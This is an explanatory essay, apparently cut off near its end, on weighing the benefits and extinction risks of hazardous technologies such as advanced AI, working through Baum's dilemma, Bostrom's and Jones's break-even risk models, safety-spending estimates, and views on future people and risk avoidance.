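# Weighing the benefits and dangers of hazardous technologies, and existential risk treated as a reliability problem

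## The choice and the concepts needed to discuss it

A few technologies could do great good if they work, but could end civilisation or permanently cripple it if they fail. People have raised this worry about nuclear weapons, particle colliders, experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, and advanced artificial intelligence. The chance of disaster differs enormously among them, and for some it may be zero, but they all require the same kind of decision about whether to go ahead, when, and under what conditions.

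Seth Baum, a researcher at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, calls this decision a great downside dilemma. In *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (2014), he defines the term as any situation in which civilisation must choose whether to take a risk that would greatly improve the human condition if it paid off, but would cause a catastrophe that could end civilisation if it did not. His early example is the first atomic bomb test in 1945, before which some physicists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

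One of Baum's later examples is a scheme to cool the planet at a fairly low price by putting particles in the stratosphere to block some sunlight. The particles drop out within five or ten years, so somebody has to keep replacing them. If a war or a pandemic stopped the injections, temperatures would rise quickly towards where they would have been without the particles, and the heat would hit a population already weakened by the first disaster. Baum thinks this "double catastrophe" could cause human extinction.

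His other example is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that is capable across a wide range of domains, as people are. An AGI that did what people intended might end poverty and pollution. Baum also reports, without treating it as settled, the view that an AGI with badly chosen goals would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

Baum compares the choice to a game of Russian roulette for a million dollars. Most people would refuse to play, but someone penniless and ill, with few years left, might reasonably accept. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) objects to this comparison for AI. He prefers to compare the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation, because the patient who declines surgery is also in danger. The two comparisons are more alike than they seem, since Baum's desperate player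 is in much the same position as the patient. In both, the merit of the gamble depends on how bad, and how dangerous, life would be without it.

### Existential catastrophe and irreversibility

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. An existential risk is a risk of such an event. The definition goes back to Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which called a risk existential if a bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The philosopher Toby Ord later sorted these outcomes into extinction, a collapse of civilisation without recovery, and a dystopia without escape.

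The definition leaves out most of what people call catastrophes. Bostrom excludes a world war fought with conventional weapons, and even a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, because humanity could eventually recover from either. Ord did not regard COVID-19 as a plausible existential threat, according to Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020). However, a nuclear war that left survivors would qualify if they remained at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returned.

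It is hard to verify that a catastrophe is permanent. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, imagines a totalitarian regime that takes over the world with the help of AI. An observer shortly afterwards might well call this an existential catastrophe, but could not be certain that the regime would last. Greaves therefore considers definitions based on prospects, under which an event is an existential catastrophe if it destroys a large fraction of the value that one could reasonably expect from humanity's future. She acknowledges that "a large fraction" is vague and could reasonably mean 90% or 50%.

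A permanent halt to technology might itself meet the definition of an existential catastrophe. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, lists "permanent stagnation" as one class of existential catastrophe. Mitcham (2021), in *Engineering Existential Risks*, quotes Ord's view that a regime which permanently froze technology would probably have caused such a catastrophe, and remarks that Ord's idea of human flourishing puts humanity's potential ahead of what people actually have. Someone who rejects that priority can accept that extinction is an existential catastrophe and still deny that a stable, modest, low-technology world would be one. The objection that a halt would itself be catastrophic matters for any proposal to give up a technology for good, but it has much less force against a proposal to wait, because a delay leaves the potential intact.

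Irreversibility changes how people can manage existential risks. These risks "allow no second chances", as Ord (2020) writes in *The Precipice*, so they call for foresight rather than trial and error.

People also cannot use the lessons of an existential catastrophe to do better next time. When an airliner crashes, investigators find the faulty part, manufacturers change it, and later passengers fly more safely. Bostrom points out that humanity's habits of dealing with danger grew out of events such as Chernobyl, Bhopal, the world wars and influenza. Each was terrible, but people survived and could change their ways. Nobody would remain to learn from extinction, and the survivors of a permanent collapse or an inescapable tyranny would understand very well what had gone wrong but be unable to put it right.

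The third missing element is compensation. Societies tolerate many dangerous activities partly because those who cause harm can pay for it, through damages or insurance. Bostrom observes in a footnote that only a fool would bet on human extinction, since a winner could never collect. Nobody could collect on an insurance claim or a lawsuit after extinction either, so a developer's promise to pay for any harm is worthless in the worst case.

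### One-off risk, ongoing risk and the hazard rate

Baum's two examples differ in when the danger occurs. He describes the danger of AGI as coming at launch, while the danger of the cooling scheme lasts as long as the scheme does, possibly for centuries, because another disaster could interrupt it in any year.

A one-off risk is a chance of catastrophe that civilisation faces once, when a technology is introduced. An ongoing risk is a chance of catastrophe that it faces every year that a condition lasts. Others call one-off risk "step" or "transition" risk, and ongoing risk "state" risk. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, says the distinction seems to originate in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The entry gives asteroid strikes as an example of an ongoing risk. Unless we can deflect asteroids, the chance that a large one will have hit Earth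 grows with each year that passes. This is a reason to end an ongoing risk quickly. There is no such presumption for a one-off risk, and whether haste or delay is better depends on the case.

The same technology can fall under either description. Bostrom's 2026 paper treats the launch of AI as a single dangerous event. In a footnote, he summarises a model by the economist Charles Jones in which AI carries a constant yearly risk of extinction for as long as people run it. These different assumptions about how AI fails lead to the question of when to launch it in Bostrom's model and how long to keep running it in Jones's.

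Engineers have a measure for danger that continues over time. The hazard rate is the chance of failure per unit of time, given survival so far. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a chapter of the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines it by way of two other quantities. Write F(t) for the probability that an item has failed by time t, and f(t) for the rate at which that probability is rising at time t. The hazard rate is then

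h(t) = f(t) / (1 − F(t)).

Dividing by 1 − F(t), the share still working, excludes the items that have already failed. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pumps still run, and 10 of these fail in the following year. Those 10 pumps are 1% of the original stock, but the hazard rate is about 10% a year, which is the figure that matters to anyone who depends on a pump that is still running.

Even a small hazard rate adds up. If the yearly chance of a disaster is p and stays constant, the chance of getting through t years without one is (1 − p) multiplied by itself t times. Baum cites a risk analysis that puts the chance of nuclear war at between 0.1% and 1% a year. Over a century those rates give a chance of at least one war of about 10% at the low end and 63% at the high end. (A nuclear war need not be an existential catastrophe, so these are not extinction figures.)

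NIST reserves the term "hazard rate" for items that cannot be repaired. A machine that goes back into service after each breakdown has a repair rate instead. The term suits existential catastrophe well in this respect, since by definition civilisation does not recover from one. But engineers normally estimate a hazard rate by watching many similar items fail, and there is only one human civilisation, which has not yet failed. Any figure for its hazard rate is therefore a judgement based on indirect evidence.

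One also has to say whether the rate describes the failure of an individual or of humanity. NIST traces the methods of reliability theory to nineteenth-century insurers, who used them to price maritime and life policies, and a hazard rate for individual death is still commonly used. By Bostrom's figure, about 170,000 people die every day, which is a little under 0.8% a year of a population of some eight billion. The hazard rate for existential catastrophe is separate, because births replace the dead and individual deaths can continue at this pace indefinitely without bringing extinction any nearer.

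### What is lost, and for whom

How much weight to give each hazard rate is a moral question. On the person-affecting view, only the interests of people who already exist count. On the impersonal view, the interests of people who may or may not come to exist count too. Bostrom notes that individual mortality stands out on the person-affecting view, while existential risk becomes a central concern on the impersonal view.

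In a thought experiment that Bostrom quotes in his 2013 article, the philosopher Derek Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believes most people see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. Parfit thinks the difference between the two wars is very much greater, because only the second destroys all of future history. If we count only people alive now, the second war is worse by the last 1% of them, around 80 million deaths, but those deaths are a tiny part of the loss if we also count everyone who might have lived later.

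Bostrom estimates how many people could live in the future by supposing that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. That gives 10^18 years of human life, or at least 10^16 lives of normal length, which is more than a million times the number of people alive today. He considers this estimate conservative because it leaves out space settlement.

Extinction is still harmful on the person-affecting view, because it would kill everyone. The impersonal view can't settle how bad extinction would be without a further account of how much possible lives are worth. Greaves points out that extinction is enormously bad if the value of a world is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives in it, and that it is less clear what person-affecting theories imply.

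### Expected value: a worked example

The expected value of an option is the average of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The probabilities are judgements based on the evidence available at the time. Bostrom gives the example of a cave that may hold a hungry lion. Someone who cannot tell whether it does has reason to stay out, even if the cave later proves to have been empty.

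Suppose that a society can choose one of two technologies. The safe one brings a certain benefit, as good as saving 100 million lives. The hazardous one brings a benefit ten times as large, as good as saving a billion lives, but carries a 1% chance of losing everything. Call the value of everything V, measured in billions of lives. The expected gain from the safe technology is 0.1. The expected gain from the hazardous one is a 99% chance of gaining 1, less a 1% chance of losing V:

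0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × V.

The two are equal when V is 89, that is, 89 billion lives.

| Value put on "everything" | Expected gain, safe technology | Expected gain, hazardous technology | Better in expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion lives (roughly the people now alive) | 0.1 billion | 0.91 billion | Hazardous |
| 89 billion lives | 0.1 billion | 0.1 billion | Neither |
| 10^16 lives (Bostrom's lower figure) | 0.1 billion | about −100,000 billion | Safe |

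The benefits and the 1% are the same in every row. Someone who counts only people now alive should take the gamble, while someone who accepts Bostrom's figure should refuse it, even though they agree on every fact about the technology.

Bostrom's figure can be challenged even on the impersonal view, because it is based on how long humanity could last rather than how long it is likely to last. If other sources posed a permanent 0.1% annual risk of existential catastrophe, civilisation would survive about 1,000 years on average. With a billion people alive at a time, there would be only about ten billion future lives, and the gamble would again look better.

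The example also assumes a benefit of fixed size. Baum considers an AGI with a 50% chance of killing everyone and a 50% chance of doubling the human population while people live as well as before. The expected population is the same with or without the AGI, and the possible gain equals the possible loss whatever value one puts on humanity. Baum asks whether humanity should then be indifferent, and whether a 51% chance of success would justify the launch. Someone who accepts the numbers and still answers no is denying that expected value is a sufficient guide when everything is at stake.

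There are three broad ways to reason about such a choice. A decision-maker can calculate whether the expected gain justifies the risk. Engineers and regulators can set a reliability standard and allow the technology to be used only when the evidence shows that it meets the standard. Or society can exercise restraint, refusing or postponing the technology even though it has the means to build it.

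## How much extinction risk a benefit can justify

The gamble in the worked example had a fixed 1% chance of losing everything. We can use the same calculation to find the break-even probability, the chance of catastrophe at which developing a technology is exactly as good in expectation as forgoing it. If the risk is any higher, the technology is not worth developing.

Write W0 for the welfare people can expect without the technology, W1 for the welfare they can expect if it works, and δ for the one-off chance that it kills everyone. If extinction counts as zero, development is better in expectation when

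(1 − δ) × W1 > W0.

The break-even extinction probability is δ = 1 − W0/W1, so it depends only on the ratio of welfare without the technology (W0) to welfare with it (W1). It is about 9% for a technology that raises welfare by a tenth, and 50% for one that doubles welfare, as in Baum's AGI example.

The hazardous technology in the worked example brings a benefit worth a billion lives. For someone who values everything extinction would destroy at 8 billion lives, using the technology breaks even with doing nothing at an extinction risk of 1 in 9, or about 11%. For someone who accepts Bostrom's figure of 10^16 lives, the break-even risk is about one in ten million.

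The inequality is hard to dispute for anyone who accepts expected value, but W0 and W1 are hard to measure. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, measures them by how much people consume and how long they live, while Bostrom's simplest model uses only quality-adjusted life years.

### Growth bought with a yearly risk

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts with a society that can run an advanced AI for as long as it likes. (The figures here are from this working paper; *American Economic Review: Insights* published the final version, *The AI Dilemma*, in 2024.) Each year of use makes consumption per person grow at a rate g and carries a chance δ of killing everyone. Jones later uses δ for a one-off risk instead.

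After T years of use, consumption has grown from c0 to c0·e^(gT), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). Jones simplifies by letting all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. Society picks T, faces the whole risk immediately, and the survivors consume the higher amount for ever. If u(c) is the welfare a person gets from a year of consumption c, expected welfare is proportional to

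e^(−δT) × u(c0·e^(gT)).

Population size and the rate at which society discounts the future multiply this expression by a constant, so they don't affect the best choice of T.

Now consider one more year of use. It costs a chance δ of losing u(c), and it brings extra consumption of g × c, which is worth u′(c) per unit, where u′(c) is the welfare from a little more consumption. The society should stop when the cost has risen to equal the benefit, which happens when

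u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g/δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, expressed in years of consumption. Jones estimates it for the United States from the commonly used value of a life, about $10 million. A 40-year-old might have 40 years left, which makes each year worth $250,000, or roughly six times the average annual consumption of $40,000.

Suppose that g is 10% and δ is 1%. The first year of use carries a 1% chance of losing something worth six years' consumption, an expected loss of 6% of a year's consumption. The gain is 10%, so the society should go ahead. As people get richer, each year of life becomes worth more to them, and they should stop when it is worth ten years' consumption. If δ is 2% instead, the expected loss in the first year is 12%, which exceeds the 10% gain, so the society should never switch the AI on.

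How long it takes to get from six to ten depends on risk aversion, γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Jones uses a standard family of utility functions. When γ = 1, utility is logarithmic, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. With a higher γ, each doubling adds less than the one before.

| γ | Consumption multiplied by | Years of use | Total chance of extinction |
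|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 55 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

*Best choices in Jones's simple model with g = 10% and δ = 1%. With δ = 2%, every row is zero years of use.*

With log utility, the society should accept a 1-in-3 chance of extinction for a 2-in-3 chance of becoming 55 times richer. For comparison, Jones notes that US income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870, and that Americans live roughly 50 times better than people in the least developed countries. With γ = 2, the same society should stop using the same AI once it is 57% richer.

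The answer also depends on how rich people already are. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half the US average values a year of life at only 2.5 years of their own consumption. That person should want to switch on even the AI with a 2% yearly risk, although the average American should refuse it.

### Why unlimited wealth has a limited value

The large gap between γ = 1 and γ = 2 comes from the different shapes of the two utility functions. If consumption is measured in multiples of today's US average, and both functions are set so that a year of life is worth six years' consumption today, then log utility (γ = 1) is 6 + log c. This has no upper limit, so a person who became rich enough could reach any level of welfare.

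With γ = 2, the welfare function is 7 − 1/c. Someone at today's average consumption (c = 1) has a welfare of 6. Doubling their consumption raises it to 6.5, and doubling it again raises it to 6.75. Economists call this function bounded because welfare never reaches 7, however rich the person becomes.

A bound on utility caps the risk that any amount of wealth can justify. If W0, the value of keeping today's living standards forever, is 6 and W1, the value of infinite consumption, is 7, the break-even probability is 1 − 6/7, or about 14%. Dying would take away all 6 units, while infinite consumption would add only one. Jones illustrates this in slides from an August 2025 talk on the subject, remarking that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television and that people who already live well gain more from extra years in which to enjoy it.

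### A single gamble on faster growth

In a second model, Jones has society choose once between adopting the AI permanently and never adopting it. Adoption carries a one-off risk of extinction instead of a yearly one. The alternative is also more realistic. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100. The model discounts future welfare by 1% a year after allowing for births.

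For γ = 2, total welfare without AI is 325, in units where a year at today's average living standard counts as 6. It rises to about 342 if AI raises growth to 10% a year, and to 350 if AI makes consumption infinite from the first day. The break-even probabilities of extinction are therefore 1 − 325/342, or 4.9%, and 1 − 325/350, or 7.1%.

The second figure is half of the 14% calculated above because ordinary growth would have made people richer anyway. Staying at today's living standard for ever would be worth 300 units. Infinite wealth could add 50 units to that, but 2% growth would add 25 of them anyway.

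| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

*Break-even probabilities in Jones's second model.*

Jones uses γ = 1.01 as a close stand-in for log utility. If γ were 1 or less, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. He finds this result unappealing and points out that much of economics assumes a γ above 1. He also suggests in his slides that entrepreneurs may not be very risk averse. If so, the people building AI may be willing to accept far more risk than the other people exposed to it.

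The better the world would do without a technology, the less risk the technology can justify. This also holds in the model with a yearly risk, where Jones had assumed no growth outside AI. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, added 2% growth for the years when the AI is off and spread the risk over time. For near-log utility, 10% growth with the AI on and a 1% yearly risk, the best period of use fell from 37 years to 15. In another case, Houlden found that a society that would otherwise have used the AI for a while should not use it at all.

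### Longer lives and extinction risk

Jones's most surprising result, shown in the last two columns of the table, is that longer lives raise the acceptable risk far more than greater wealth does. Someone with γ = 2 should accept only a 4.9% risk for rapid growth, and even infinite wealth would barely change that threshold. If the AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, doubling life expectancy to 200 years, the acceptable risk rises about sixfold to 29%.

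Jones explains that lower mortality is "in the same units" as extinction risk. Medicine adds years of life and extinction takes them away, so we can compare the two directly. Extra consumption first has to be converted into welfare, and it adds less welfare as people get richer. It also makes no difference to an individual whether they die from cancer or from AI. If an AI removed a yearly 0.5% risk of dying from disease and added a yearly 0.4% risk of extinction, each person would be slightly less likely to die each year.

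The size of the effect can be checked roughly by hand. Total welfare is close to the welfare of one year divided by the sum of the discount rate and the death rate. Halving the death rate lowers this sum from 2% to 1.5%, so welfare rises by a third and the break-even probability is about 25%. Faster growth accounts for only the last few points. (With no discounting at all, doubling lifespans would justify a 50% risk in a simple example of Jones's, a result that depends on how one counts future generations.)

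This is a strong argument for a risky AI only if the medical progress depends on that AI. Jones thinks an AI that could raise growth to 10% would surely bring medical advances too, which is plausible, but he assumes rather than derives the halved death rate. In his slides, he asks whether developers should focus on narrow AI, for instance in medical research. If narrow AI could halve the death rate without any risk of extinction, people would live longer under either option, and by Jones's formula the break-even probability for the dangerous AI would drop from 29% to about 4%.

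### Bostrom's go/no-go model

Bostrom applies the inequality to length of life alone, on the person-affecting view. In his first model, society launches superintelligence either now or never, and launching carries a chance x of killing everyone immediately.

He assumes that the average person now alive has about 40 years left. Global life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30, and he rounds the difference. After a successful launch, he supposes, medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, around 0.07% a year. At that constant rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. Launching raises life expectancy if

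(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below 97.1%.

The general formula also allows for quality of life. Let m0 be the yearly hazard rate for individual death before the launch and m1 the rate after a successful one, and let q0 and q1 be the quality of life before and after. When the hazard rate is constant, life expectancy is one divided by that rate, so W0 is q0/m0 and W1 is q1/m1. Launching is then better if

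x < 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0).

If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 33.3%. Bostrom calculates that it would rise to 66.7% if life also became twice as good, and to 93.3% if life became ten times as good.

Bostrom's model shows that, on its assumptions, launching raises life expectancy at any extinction risk below 97%. He does not claim that a risk that high is acceptable, and he writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply particular policy recommendations". The result does contradict the claim that anyone who wants to live longer must oppose a launch with even a 10% risk.

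The threshold depends heavily on two factors that the simple model leaves out and Bostrom's later models include. The first is discounting. If people care less about years in the distant future, most of the 1,400 years lose most of their value. With a yearly discount rate of ρ and the same quality of life before and after, the threshold becomes 1 − (m1 + ρ)/(m0 + ρ), which gives the following results.

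| Change in average remaining life | No discounting | 1% a year | 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 1,400 years | 97% | 69% | 44% |
| 40 to 60 years | 33% | 24% | 15% |
| 100 to 200 years | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |

The last row uses Jones's lifespans. Most of the gap between his figure of 29% and Bostrom's 97% disappears when both calculations use the same lifespans and discount rate.

Second, the simple model ignores that people may not value every extra year equally. It values 1,400 years at exactly 35 times as much as 40 years. Bostrom observes that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, although the toss would not change their expected number of years. His later models represent this reluctance with a number similar to γ but applied to years of life, and he takes its value, 0.26, from research in health economics. Using that value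 in the simple model without discounting lowers the threshold from 97% to about 93% for the long extension, and from 33% to about 26% for the short one. Discounting therefore makes much more difference than this degree of caution.

### How far the assumptions can be trusted

Jones uses yearly risks of 1% and 2% as illustrations and calls them "completely made up". Under log utility, the best choice is 40 years of use at the lower risk and none at the higher, and he thinks any honest range of uncertainty includes both risks. The second model avoids this problem by calculating a threshold that readers can compare with their own estimate of the risk.

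In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the exact question. For someone with γ = 2, both figures are above the threshold for 10% growth alone and well below the threshold for growth with longer lives. That person's choice therefore depends on whether they expect AI to extend life, which the survey cannot settle.

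Comparing a threshold with an overall estimate of risk can also be misleading. Jones observes that AI is most likely to be dangerous when it is also most likely to make people rich, because both come from great capability. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI will be powerful enough to raise growth to 10%, and that only such an AI could kill everyone. An overall risk of 4% would then mean a risk of 8% if the AI is that powerful. The 8% is the figure to compare with a threshold of 4.9%, because the threshold assumes that the growth arrives if people survive.

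Jones sets the value of death at zero, but any other number would give the same result if he kept the same difference in value between life and death. The size of that difference does affect the result, and he fixes it by assuming that a year of life is worth six years' consumption. With γ = 2 and infinite consumption, the break-even probability would drop from 7.1% to 3.8% if a year of life were worth twelve years' consumption, and rise to 12.5% if it were worth three. The six-year figure is based on valuing a life at $10 million, which is similar to the values US agencies use when they decide on safety rules. Such rules usually change each person's risk of death by a tiny amount, and nobody knows whether the same value holds for the death of everyone at once.

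A failed launch could also turn out better or worse than extinction. If D is the welfare that follows a failure, the break-even probability becomes (W1 − W0)/(W1 − D). For a technology that would raise welfare from 100 to 150, this probability is 33% if D is zero. It falls to 20% if failure means a permanent tyranny that people would find worse than death, with D at −100. Bostrom considers the possibility that a failure could be better than extinction. He thinks it far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with what people want, would kill everyone, and concludes that the tolerable chance of creating one could plausibly be as high as 100% on his assumptions.

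The most serious objection is that both models measure the loss only by each person's chance of dying. Jones acknowledges that his model therefore treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of human extinction. Bostrom says in a footnote that his probability of doom can also be read as the expected share of the population that dies. By this reasoning, a 97% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 97% of people, with centuries of extra life for the remaining 3%. Few people would think the extra life justifies those deaths, and anyone who agrees with Parfit about extinction should think the 97% chance of extinction is even worse.

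Jones says that many people feel the two risks should not be symmetric, and that this could justify lower thresholds. His thresholds are therefore better read as upper limits for anyone who thinks extinction is worse than the sum of the individual deaths. If someone with γ = 3 should refuse a 5% risk of extinction in exchange for infinite wealth when extinction counts only as many deaths, they have even more reason to refuse it when extinction counts as something worse.

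Some people would rather name a threshold directly than calculate one. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of existential catastrophe that someone would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He puts his own at perhaps 2%.

### How much to spend on lowering the risk

The analysis so far treats the risk as fixed, so society can only accept or reject the technology. Jones notes that this leaves out spending on safety, which might bring the risk below the threshold. For someone with a threshold of 4.9%, an AI with a 6% risk is too dangerous, but removing a third of that risk would lower it to 4%. The gamble would then be worth taking if the safety work did not cost too much.

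In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that people will develop AI and asks how much they should pay to make it safer. He begins by comparing AI with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP when faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He admits that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount, so the comparison mainly shows that societies do make sacrifices of this size.

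The main argument rests on the value of a life. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the US GDP per person of about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, this would justify spending around 5% of GDP a year if the money removed the risk entirely.

Spending probably would not remove all of the risk, so Jones models how effective it would be. People in the model choose how much of their income to give up now to reduce a one-off risk that arrives at the end of a period. They value only their own lives, not those of future generations. In the baseline case, the risk is 1% and arrives after ten years. Half of it cannot be removed, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the rest, lowering the total to 0.75%. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

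| Change from the baseline | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people count as much as one more population of today's size | 29.5% |

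*Results from Jones's spending model.*

These are very large sums for a reduction of a third of a percentage point. They are this large because a life is worth well over a hundred years' consumption, so even a small change in everyone's chance of dying is worth a great deal.

The recommended spending can also drop abruptly to zero. By a rough rule that Jones derives, even the first dollar is not worth spending if the product of three numbers is below one: the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years available, and the amount people would pay to be rid of the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline case, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If safety spending were only a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best amount to spend would be zero. The best amount would also be zero if the original risk were 0.1%.

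To allow for this uncertainty, Jones ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The risk ranged from 0% to 2%, and the share of it that could be removed ranged from none to all. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

In the simulations, spending is justified under a wide range of assumptions, but the averages depend on ranges that Jones chose himself. The least certain assumption is how much risk a given sum would remove. No one has measured this for AI, and the first billion dollars might reduce the risk by far more or far less than the model implies. Jones also assumes that society could usefully spend trillions of dollars a year on the problem, which seems doubtful for a small field of research.

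The case for spending a smaller sum is much stronger. In the August 2025 slides, Jones says $100 billion, a third of 1% of US GDP, is straightforward to justify. According to a column on the news site DT Next, actual spending is 0.03% of what Jones said could be justified. Even if that estimate missed nine-tenths of the relevant spending, the true total would still be below 1% of his figure.

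## Whose interests count, and who may take the risk

The 97% threshold in Bostrom's go/no-go model is based only on the eight billion people alive today. Each would gain 1,360 years from a successful launch, or about 11 trillion years in total. Bostrom estimates that future people could live a total of 10^18 years on Earth. If those years also count, and future people would live equally well with or without the technology, extinction would destroy roughly 90,000 times as much life as the technology could add. The break-even probability of extinction then drops from 97% to about 0.001%.

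The threshold falls sharply even if future people count for much less than we do. If a year of a future person's life counted for a thousandth of a year of ours, the threshold would still be only about 1%. It would return to 89% if the year counted for a millionth.

### A small cut in risk against a long delay

In *Astronomical waste*, Bostrom (2003) concludes that utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the total well-being they contain, should put all their effort into safety rather than speed. By safety he means the probability that people eventually settle space at all. He concludes this even though delay seems to give utilitarians a reason to hurry. Very advanced technology could let an enormous population live happily across the reachable universe, so every year before that happens is a year of good lives that nobody gets to live.

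An existential catastrophe would destroy nearly all of the future's value, far more than a delay would. Suppose civilisation can expect a billion good years, each equally valuable. A one-year delay loses a billionth of the total, while lowering the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point gains a hundredth of it, so the extra safety is worth a delay of up to ten million years. By the same reasoning, getting the technology a year sooner justifies at most an extra one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe.

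The number of people alive at any one time cancels out of this comparison, but it matters when safety competes with other good causes. In his 2013 article, Bostrom calculates that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives, even if humanity never leaves Earth. He assumes that lives usually have positive value, that their values add up, and that a life matters equally whenever it occurs and whether or not the person exists yet.

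The comparison with delay also depends on civilisation having a long future. If civilisation were expected to last only 1,000 years, raising its chance of survival by one percentage point would be worth a delay of about ten years.

In 2003, Bostrom wrote that utilitarians with a person-affecting view should accept a modified version of his conclusion. The modification is drastic with the numbers from his go/no-go model, in which the average person alive today has 40 years left. About 2.5% of people alive today would die in each year of waiting, so one percentage point of safety is worth a delay of only about five months.

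### Discounting the future less

One might expect that giving more weight to the future always lowers the acceptable risk. Jones shows that it can also raise it.

In his second model, the total weight on each successive year's welfare shrinks at a rate r, which is the discount rate plus the death rate minus the birth rate. Births lower r because they add people who can enjoy the future, and deaths raise r. In the baseline case, r is 2%.

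With γ = 2, a year at today's living standard is worth 6 units and infinite consumption is worth 7. If AI makes consumption infinite from the first day, total welfare W1 is 7/r. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and total welfare W0 is 7/r − 1/(r + 0.02). The break-even probability is then

1 − W0/W1 = r / (7 × (r + 0.02)).

This gives 7.1% when r is 2% and 3.1% when r is 0.55%, and the figure approaches zero as r does. Ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to 7 units, so the AI only improves the early part of history. The less we discount the future, the smaller the share of its value that lies in that early part, while extinction still destroys all of the future's value.

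If the AI also halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, it lowers the rate r. In Jones's example, the birth rate exceeds the discount rate by 0.45 percentage points, so r is 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it. The weighted length of the future is one divided by r, or about 180 years without AI and 2,000 years with it. The future with AI is worth roughly 11 times as much, so a gamble on it breaks even at a 91% risk of extinction.

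| γ | Baseline discounting | Less discounting | Baseline, death rate halved | Less discounting, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 93.4% | 91.0% | 95.1% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 3.1% | 30.4% | 91.2% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.9% | 26.9% | 91.0% |

*Break-even probabilities in Jones's model when AI makes consumption infinite.*

Both results follow from the ratio W0/W1. Counting future people lowers the threshold if the technology does little for them, as in the calculation with 10^18 years of life. It raises the threshold if the technology makes every later generation much better off.

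The result above 90% also depends on population growth. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate permanently speeds up population growth. He addresses this with a second example, in which the number of births each year stays the same and people live twice as long. The population then settles at twice its former size, and the threshold is 50% without discounting.

But that example assumes room for twice as many people. If the planet can support only a fixed number, longer lives mean fewer births. The two changes cancel out in r, and the threshold drops towards zero again as we discount the future less. Someone who only adds up years of life sees no gain in replacing two 100-year lives with one 200-year life. Longer lives on a full planet are a large benefit only if the length of each person's life matters, as it does for people who already exist under the person-affecting view.

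### When a sure thing is better than a better average

All these thresholds depend on the assumption that people should maximise expected value. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew rejects that assumption in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022).

Pettigrew imagines a birdwatcher, Sheila, who enjoys each new species as much as the last. At one nature reserve, she is certain to see 49 new species. At another, she has a 50% chance of seeing 100 and a 50% chance of seeing none. The second reserve offers 50 on average, but he thinks Sheila can reasonably prefer the first.

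Risk aversion in the sense of γ can't explain her choice, because the hundredth bird gives her as much pleasure as the first. Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, calls her attitude "risk avoidance" to distinguish it from risk aversion. A risk-avoidant person gives extra weight to the worst outcomes simply because they are the worst.

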